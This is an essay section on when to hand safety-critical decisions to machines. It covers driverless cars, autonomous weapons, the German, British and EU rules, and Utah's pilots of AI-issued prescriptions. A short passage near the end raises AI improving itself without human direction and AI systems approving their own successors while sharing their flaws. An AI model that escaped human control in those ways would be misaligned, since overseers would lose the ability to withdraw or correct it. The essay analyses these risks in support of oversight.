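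The philosopher Linda Eggert (2023) distinguishes blame from compensation. An insurer or a government can compensate victims without anyone being guilty, so having nobody to blame mainly prevents punishment. Eggert sees value in holding wrongdoers to account, but doubts that it could justify more deaths. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year and courts can blame someone for 80 of those deaths, while machines would kill 20 people and leave nobody to blame. Keeping human drivers so that courts could blame someone would mean 80 more deaths a year.

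### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes a person takes the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can likewise absorb the blame for an automated system and protect the company that built it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 Air France crash, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the surprised crew stalled it. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

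The legal aftermath of the Uber test car's fatal crash in 2018 followed a similar pattern. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been streaming a television programme and was partly to blame. But the software had also failed to identify the victim as a pedestrian, and Uber had given one person the job of watching for rare errors, which people do badly.

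This is a stronger objection to partial automation than to a full handover. When a car with driver assistance crashes, there is always a driver to blame, but a driverless taxi has none. Lawmakers can also decide in advance who will answer for a crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an approved car drives itself, and makes a company answer to regulators instead.

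### Sharing the cost among users

In 2015 the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin asked who should pay when a driverless car crashes. They worried that manufacturers who had to pay for every crash might stop developing cars that would save lives. Passengers could be liable for failing to intervene, but only if they had a real chance to foresee and prevent the crash. A duty to watch the road would also make the car useless to a blind person.

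Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's solution is for all users to share the cost of deaths through a tax or compulsory insurance. They argue that all users expose other people to a risk for their own benefit, and that a user whose car kills someone has done nothing worse than the others and has only been unlucky. If a million cars kill 20 people a year and each death costs $8 million, each user would pay $160 a year.

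The sum is affordable, but sharing it equally would give manufacturers little reason to improve their cars. Insurers could correct this by charging more for models with worse records. The scheme deals only with the cost of crashes, so it would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone to be responsible for each death in war.

### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that something is wrong with autonomous weapons even if they never choose a wrong target. They imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill members of the ethnic group his country is fighting. The war is just, and he kills only enemy soldiers whom the laws of war allow him to kill. Many people would still object to sending him, although his actions are the same as a decent soldier's. Purves and colleagues think this is because he kills for the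 wrong reasons. They think a machine has no reasons at all, so it can't kill for the right ones either.

The racist soldier may trouble people partly because he would murder civilians if he thought he could get away with it. A machine with no hatred doesn't pose that danger. Purves and colleagues also consider a sociopathic soldier, who is closer to a machine because he feels nothing about killing. Even then, it is hard to separate distaste for his character from fear of what he might do next.

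A landmine that could tell soldiers from children would be much less harmful than an ordinary one, which kills whoever steps on it. But Purves and colleagues' objection applies only to the smarter mine, because only that mine would select its targets. They accept this awkward implication, and reply that a large enough benefit can outweigh the objection. They say the same of autonomous weapons in general, so the number of deaths still matters on their view.

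Eggert makes a related argument about trust, that people should leave moral judgments only to those who can recognise what is at stake and want to do the right thing. This is why nobody would appoint a psychopath as a judge. Like Purves and colleagues, Eggert treats this as one consideration among several, which matters a great deal when a court sentences someone but not at all when a machine sorts recycling.

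### Cars, defibrillators and ventilators

Many safety-critical decisions require little moral judgment. A car can brake for a pedestrian without judging the person's moral worth. Purves and colleagues therefore hoped that their objection would mostly not apply to driverless cars, which would save lives by seeing better and reacting faster than people. Similarly, an implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock without human approval. It may deliver a shock by mistake, but few people would say that it wrongs the patient by acting without reasons of its own.

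The objection therefore depends on the decision, not the type of device. Hospital software that chose which of two patients got the last ventilator would have to weigh one person's claim to live against another's, whereas a ship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles need not judge anyone, even though it is a weapon.

Driving falls in between. When a car passes a cyclist with a lorry coming the other way, the space it leaves on each side affects how much danger the cyclist, the passengers and the lorry driver face. But engineers and regulators can choose that trade-off in advance and explain it publicly, so people's reasons still determine what the car does. This is harder with software that learns from examples, because it may keep a distance that nobody chose. Engineers can still measure and change that distance.

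### Programming a machine to do what a person should not

Francis and Karhu (2023) argue in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* that engineers sometimes shouldn't make a machine do what a good person would do in its place, because people program a machine before they know whom its actions will help or harm.

In their main example, three unconscious patients have blood types A, B and AB. Their disease is about to develop into one of three equally likely forms. Each form kills two of the patients and spares the one with the matching blood type. A drug would save those two but kill the patient who would have lived, and either all three must receive it or none.

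A doctor who waits until the form is known would have to kill an identifiable healthy patient to save two others, which most people think is wrong. Someone who programs a medical robot beforehand doesn't know who the victim will be. Programming the robot to give the drug lowers each patient's chance of dying from two in three to one in three, so all three have reason to want it. Francis and Karhu conclude that people may program the robot to give the drug, even though a doctor should not give it by hand later.

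Driverless cars could face similar choices. Suppose a car is about to hit two pedestrians and can avoid them only by swerving into a third person. Many people would think it wrong for a driver to swerve. But if everyone is equally likely to be any of the three, a car programmed to swerve halves each person's risk of being hit in such cases. This justification fails if the third person is usually, for example, a cyclist, because cyclists would then face more danger for other people's benefit.

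Rare situations also matter more to a designer than to a driver. Other philosophers have suggested that engineers could ignore some moral limits in situations a car will hardly ever meet. Francis and Karhu reply that if each of 100,000 cars has a 0.01% chance of meeting such a situation, the chance that none of them will is only about 0.0045%, so the designer should assume that at least one will.

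The argument depends on people being able to predict what the machine will do. The patients' odds improve only if the robot gives the drug. But by the time the drug is due, the doctors know who will die and may feel obliged to stop the robot. Francis and Karhu therefore limit their claim to cases in which nobody can interfere. They also suggest that a fair program may resemble a fair lottery, whose result people should respect even when they dislike it.

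Predictability matters for deterrence too. Francis and Karhu imagine police robots that respond to any kidnapping with immediate lethal force, killing the hostages as well. If every would-be kidnapper knew this, there might be no kidnappings, although no officer should order such an attack. They argue that a machine that would destroy the world in response to a nuclear launch could similarly deter one, but only if rival states were certain to act rationally and nothing could go wrong. The false alarm that Petrov dismissed in 1983 shows how unsafe it is to assume that nothing can go wrong.

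These arguments for programming a machine are therefore weakest in the situation Matthias described, where engineers can't predict what the machine will do and so can't tell the people it may harm that its program improves their chances. Engineers can justify the program when they can predict what the machine will do, but then they are also responsible for the result.

### Consent

Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with cars, whether a person or an AI is driving. If a lack of consent were enough to rule out driverless cars, it would rule out ordinary traffic too.

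Simpson and Müller compare the problem to a dam built above a village that often floods. The villagers face a new danger, because the dam could burst. But if a burst is less likely to kill them than the old floods were, the dam has made them safer. Simpson and Müller also discuss several policies for a population of 20 million, two of which come from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Yearly risk of death | Expected deaths | Is anyone in more danger than before? |
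|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 | No |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 | No |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the rest | 11 | Yes, 1 million people face five times the risk |
| Remove the risk for half and reduce it for the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 | No |

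Protecting most people while putting a million in greater danger saves more lives than halving everyone's risk. But those million people could reasonably object that nobody asked for their consent. Nobody has this complaint under the last policy, even though it also benefits people unequally, because everyone is safer than before.

The objection about consent is still strong before the break-even point. A company that tests a car on public roads while it is more dangerous than a human driver exposes pedestrians to extra risk, mostly for the benefit of people who will use the roads later. Doctors may not experiment on patients this way without their consent. A city can't get consent from every pedestrian, but its elected government can decide whether to allow the tests and require safety drivers or low speeds to keep the risk no higher than that of ordinary traffic. Once the cars are clearly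 safer for every group on the road, lack of consent is no longer a good reason to ban them.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. It is the hardest case for the long-run argument, because the machine is meant to kill and its victims have not consented. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin nevertheless argued that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or desire for revenge, and it can hold its fire until attacked because it has no life to protect. Arkin proposed software that would block any attack that broke those laws.

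Arkin compared robots with the average soldier, using a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. About 10% of the soldiers and marines said they had hit civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* says this survey makes Arkin's claim much more plausible. But evidence that soldiers behave badly can't show that machines would do better, and the figures that blame drivers for most crashes have the same limitation.

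The roboticist Noel Sharkey replied that machines can't reliably tell a fighter from a civilian. The difference may depend on whether a man with a rifle is attacking, guarding his farm or trying to surrender. AI has improved greatly since that exchange, so recognition may now be a smaller problem. But autonomous weapons have no public record comparable to Waymo's. Enemies try to deceive them, results from one battle don't reliably predict results in the next, and the army that uses a weapon often decides how to count the dead. Simpson and Müller would allow autonomous weapons only if they put civilians at less risk than human armies do, and at as little risk as the technology permits. Nobody has shown that any autonomous weapon meets those conditions in a real war.

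A more accurate weapon could still increase the total number of deaths. If robots halved the civilian deaths in each battle but governments fought more than twice as many battles because their own soldiers were safe, more civilians would die. Extra travel could cancel the benefit of a safer car in the same way.

Other critics think a human must make any decision to kill, regardless of how many people die. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges this view, including the claim that a combatant who kills must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. That claim would also count against much of modern warfare. An artillery crew firing at targets 20 miles away may never see the people it kills and may be in little danger.

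A better objection is that soldiers can refuse orders. Francis and Karhu note that an autonomous weapon is, in one sense, working properly if it fires at an innocent civilian on a valid order. A government with a robot army would not need thousands of people to agree to shoot protesters, and more accurate robots would only make the government more powerful. Soldiers are an imperfect safeguard because they often obey such orders. Arkin's software could refuse unlawful orders, but the government might be able to rewrite it.

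Requiring a person to approve each attack would preserve some of that safeguard. Sparrow expected armies to abandon the requirement eventually, because a person may be too slow and an enemy can jam the radio link. Once one country dropped it, others would be under pressure to follow. A country that feared this could still accept limits if its rivals accepted them too, which is the main argument for international rules.

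On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states favoured a binding agreement, but the US and Russia were reluctant. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but the talks work by consensus, so any country can block a decision. ABC News also reported activists' claims that drones able to choose their own targets are already in limited use.

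Three days earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restricting the rest. Such rules could still allow a ship's automatic gun to shoot down missiles, but they would forbid a robot to choose which people to kill, even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers. If Arkin is right about robots, some civilians would die because of that ban, and its supporters would have to argue that keeping the power to kill in many people's hands matters more than saving those civilians.

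## Tests for deciding when to hand over control

An international ban could settle in advance which decisions weapons may make. For most other machines, regulators have to decide case by case, usually before anyone knows how many people the machine will kill. Governments and researchers have proposed several tests. Some compare the machine with human drivers, while others check whether people can still stop it.

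### Germany's balance of risks

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed 14 people, including lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, to write ethical rules for self-driving cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which di Fabio chaired, produced 20 rules, which became the basis for the law that allowed driverless cars on German roads in 2021.

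Under the commission's main rule, a government may license automated driving only if it is expected to cause at least somewhat less harm than human driving, which the commission calls "a positive balance of risks". Engineers now usually use "positive risk balance" for a slightly weaker condition, that a machine causes no more harm overall than the people it replaces. If the balance is positive, the commission did not consider the remaining unavoidable risks a reason to keep the cars off the road. It compared the cars to electronically controlled lifts, which people feared at first but which are now among the safest forms of transport.

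The word "promises" means that a forecast is enough to satisfy the rule. That is sensible, because no company can prove a low death rate before release, but the rule doesn't specify how confident the regulator must be in the forecast. In the earlier example of a shared failure, the machines pass if the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 and fail if it is 1 in 500, but a regulator couldn't tell which is true. The rule also doesn't specify whether drunk drivers count towards the human benchmark.

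Under another of the commission's rules, automated driving is justifiable only if attacks and built-in weaknesses would not do enough harm to "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport". But confidence is a poor measure of harm. The stalled taxis in Wuhan alarmed the Chinese government without injuring anyone, while a deadly fault would not reduce confidence if nobody noticed it.

The commission also thought that introducing automated driving might be "socially and ethically mandated" if this would reduce harm. But it considered a legal duty to use fully automated cars ethically questionable if it reduced a person to "a mere network element". This position supports Slotkin's campaign to allow driverless cars more than it supports a ban on human driving.

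The commission based this view on human autonomy, meaning people's freedom to make their own choices and take responsibility for them. It wanted governments to balance the greatest possible freedom of choice against other people's freedom and safety. Since human drivers endanger pedestrians, this could still justify a ban on human driving if driverless cars became much safer. The commission was also wary of central control of all cars, unless total surveillance of road users could be safely ruled out.

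The German rules allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but even they do not always permit the option with the fewest deaths. People who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved in it, so a car may not swerve onto a pavement and kill one pedestrian to save its two passengers. It is less clear whether the car may swerve away from two pedestrians towards a third, since none of the three created the risk.

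### Britain's careful and competent driver

According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024 and requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads should be safer with these cars than without them.

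Courts and prosecutors already judge human drivers by the careful and competent standard, which the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes as the legal benchmark. This standard is higher than average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk or distracted. The government gives no figure for how much higher. In the earlier example where 10% of drivers cause half of all deaths, the other 90% have a death rate 44% below average. If careful and competent drivers resemble that 90%, a self-driving car would have to be 44% safer than the average driver to match them.

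The government published ten draft principles in June 2026. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), they mostly describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the conditions the car can handle. The cars should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. Any comparison with human drivers should use similar places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

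Some people had asked for a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected the idea because British trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target. It also said that safety varies between types of road, some police forces' crash records are unreliable, and crash statistics arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a car. Companies would instead provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. British officials have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess automated cars in pilots.

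The weakest part of the test is the department's expectation that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. Examiners can pass a learner after a short drive because people who handle ordinary junctions well can usually cope with an unfamiliar one. Machines may have stranger gaps in their abilities. Waymo's cars avoid most kinds of crash better than people do, yet they kept driving into closed work zones. A behavioural test can also miss failures that cars share, such as a thousand cars that each drive perfectly alone all stopping at the same moment.

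The Act's second aim may become harder to meet if roads become safer without driverless cars. Britain wants to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on its roads by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. Suppose it did so without driverless cars and people drove as much as before. A driverless car that killed or seriously injured half as many people per mile as the average driver of 2022 to 2024 would then kill or seriously injure 43% more than the average driver of 2035.

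The Act would let the government require self-driving cars to be safer than a careful and competent driver, but the draft requires them to be as safe as one. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that a standard stricter than planned international rules could delay the cars and their benefits. Critics thought the proposed standard was too low for machines that never get tired. When the previous government consulted on a similar standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

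No company has yet had to meet the standard. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the department still had to consult on the process for authorising cars. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), lawyers who reviewed the proposals that June, noted that the government had not listed any vehicle as automated under an earlier law from 2018.

### Several conditions instead of one

Koopman agrees that driverless cars should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, but treats this as one condition among several:

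1. The cars cause no more harm overall than comparable cars with human drivers.
2. They drive defensively, avoiding crashes as well as a competent professional driver would.
3. They do not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users.
4. They have no unresolved defects of the kind that would lead to a recall.
5. They obey the rules of the road, except where a reasonable driver would be justified in breaking them.
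6. They do nothing negligent enough to cost a human driver their licence.

Koopman also wants companies to follow industry safety standards, and counts any increase in deaths from extra travel against the cars. A car must meet every condition, but it doesn't have to be perfect at any of them. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing". Koopman compares the conditions to the needs of people shut in a room, who must have both air and water, and more air doesn't help someone who has no water.

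A regulator who wanted only to minimise deaths could decide differently. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and the city can replace the drivers with one of two self-driving programs.

| Who drives | Deaths in vehicles | Pedestrian deaths | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Program B | 45 | 15 | 60 |

A regulator who minimises deaths chooses Program A. Koopman's third condition rules it out because pedestrian deaths rise by half, so the city would have to choose Program B and accept 20 more deaths a year. If Program A were the only one available, the city would still have to reject it. People would keep driving, and 60 more would die each year than under Program A.

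Koopman accepts that meeting all the conditions may save fewer lives at first, and expects companies to reduce deaths further once the public has accepted the cars. The third condition also gives the makers of Program A a strong reason to protect pedestrians. Insisting on it would result in 60 more deaths if they can solve the problem in a year, but 60 more every year if they never solve it. A rule that rejects any car for failing a single condition doesn't account for this difference. A regulator could reasonably permit a small, temporary increase in risk to one group if the alternative were many more deaths overall.

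Some of the conditions are also hard to verify. In 2022 pedestrians made up about 18% of US road deaths. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show that it was no more dangerous to them than human drivers are.

Regulators can judge defects and rule-breaking much sooner than they can compare death rates, because a few incidents may be enough. California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways because of a few incidents, but it would have had to wait for far more driving to compare death rates there.

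The licence condition raises the question of whether the driver is each car or the program that drives them all. If each of 4,000 cars commits a serious offence once in ten years, the program commits 400 a year. No state would let a person with that record drive, but each car's record would look fairly ordinary. Koopman leaves open how to count such offences, but rejects both ignoring them and waiting for a disaster.

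### The power to intervene

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Systems that pose greater risks or act more independently need more oversight. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws and does not cover military systems, so Article 14 matters more for uses such as sorting emergency calls.

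A company could satisfy Article 14 with a suitable design, clear instructions and a working way to stop the system. Meeting these requirements does not show that the supervisor reduces harm, and studies suggest that people often supervise badly. The supervisor in the earlier override example could have every power Article 14 requires and still make a reliable machine's results worse. A stricter test would run the machine with and without a supervisor and compare the results.

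But Article 14 requires people to be able to intervene, and doesn't require them to approve every decision. An operator could therefore reserve overrides for cases where a person has information the machine lacks.

The duty has not yet taken effect. According to Sheppard's *Healthy AI*, most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, with some deadlines extending to August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and the August 2028 date to AI built into certain regulated products.

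On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would seek an international agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham was especially worried that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

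If "control" meant final authority over every decision, Burnham's principle would rule out the long-run argument. It would also rule out airbags, the system that pulls fighter jets away from the ground, and the driverless cars that Britain's Act allows. Burnham's team was reportedly sceptical about self-driving cars on British streets (Ali, 2026, *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham's biggest priorities*), but the government has not repealed the Act.

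A more plausible reading is that people must decide which machines may operate and under what conditions, and must be able to withdraw them. A car could then brake or steer without human approval each time, but people could not hand over control irreversibly or let an AI approve its own successors.

A supporter of the long-run argument might object that machines could also become better than people at deciding which machines are safe. If so, the same five steps would apply to that decision. But an AI that approved other AI systems could miss the flaws it shared with them, and people might not notice until many machines had failed. A human benchmark would also be much harder to establish for such decisions than for driving, because regulators make few of them and often can't tell for years whether they were right.

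### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a way to hand over control in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI can issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI then chooses from a short list of approved creams and other skin treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

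According to the company's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two doctors must independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors review only a sample, plus every case involving a side effect or a referral to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the samples are weekly, while the company says doctors review 10% of prescriptions each month.

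To reach the next stage, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve the move in writing. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla also may not use its terms of service to avoid liability for harm from the AI's output, so victims can still sue the company.

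Critics of Utah's pilots object to the later stages. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". Members of the state medical board had already asked Utah to suspend an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was a fair answer at the time, but it could not justify removing the doctor later.

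The legal scholar Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own laws. If the AI counts as a medical device, it could also need federal approval. Nolla may therefore have to pass more than Utah's test for handing over control.

### What 500 patients can show

Even if none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. If none of 500 patients does, the upper limit is 0.6%. A small pilot could therefore easily miss a rare harm, as the table shows.

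| True rate of serious harm | Chance of seeing none in 100 patients | Chance of seeing none in 500 patients | Expected cases among 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 10 |

The second stage would therefore almost certainly reveal a common danger but would probably miss one that affects 1 patient in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that serious harm affects fewer than 1 patient in 10,000, the company would need to observe about 30,000 patients and find no cases.

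The first 100 patients provide even less evidence than the table suggests, because two doctors approve their prescriptions. If the AI suggests something dangerous and the doctors stop it, no patient is harmed, so the absence of harm in this stage reflects the safety of the AI and the doctors together. The AI's own mistakes show up as disagreements with the doctors, but only if the doctors notice them.

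Agreement is easier to measure than rare harm. If the doctors accept 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate is probably between 89% and 98%. If they accept 475 of 500, the range narrows to about 93% to 97%. The company has said clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases.

A disagreement doesn't always mean that the AI is wrong. In the first results from the renewal pilot, doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals, and the figure rose to 97% after a second doctor's review, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*. The second doctors apparently sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. Automation bias can also make agreement misleadingly high. A 95% agreement threshold treats every disagreement alike, although one of the five disputed prescriptions in every 100 could be far more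 dangerous than the other four.

The final stage would find rare mistakes slowly. If the AI issued 2,000 prescriptions a month and two were dangerous, a random 10% sample would miss both about four times in five. Reviewing every reported side effect would help, but only after patients had been harmed and told someone.

For acne creams, these limits are tolerable because serious harm is unlikely. The short list of treatments probably protects patients more than the statistics do. The pilot would provide much weaker evidence for an AI that prescribed insulin, because one wrong dose can kill. Another Utah pilot, in which the company Legion's AI renews prescriptions, has stricter stages. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Even if none of those 1,250 requests led to serious harm, the true rate of serious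 harm could still be as high as 1 in 400.

Nolla's targets also don't show whether the AI has reached the break-even point. To find out, researchers would have to compare the results of the AI's patients with those of similar patients whose doctors chose the treatment. They would also have to count people who would otherwise have gone untreated, because reaching them is the company's main argument for the pilot.

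### Missing miles

Automated driving has produced far more data than AI prescribing, but IIHS found that the US still doesn't collect what regulators need. Companies must report crashes, but they don't have to report how far their cars drove or whether a person was supervising. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

A crash count means little without the mileage. In the IIHS study, cars from Zoox, another driverless taxi company, had 10 crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Their crash rate would have been about two and a half times the human rate if they had driven 1 million miles, but about half the human rate if they had driven 5 million. Regulators can't tell which mileage is closer to the truth, or how many of those miles had a human supervisor.

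The federal database was designed mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, so it is better suited to Koopman's fourth condition than to a comparison with human drivers. Its reporting thresholds moved closer to those for human drivers in 2025, but some differences remain. A gentle bump can damage a driverless car's expensive sensors and push the repair bill over the reporting threshold, while the same bump in an ordinary car might cost too little to report. Companies also risk penalties for omitting crashes, whereas many drivers don't report theirs because they want to keep their insurance premiums down.

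David Harkey, the institute's president, said the data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The researchers got around this by reading every crash description, which would be slow for a fleet many times larger. A regulator might then not learn that a software update had made the cars more dangerous until they had driven millions more miles. Britain's Act gives the government power to demand data from companies and requires a yearly report on how the cars perform, but the rules for collecting the data are still unfinished.
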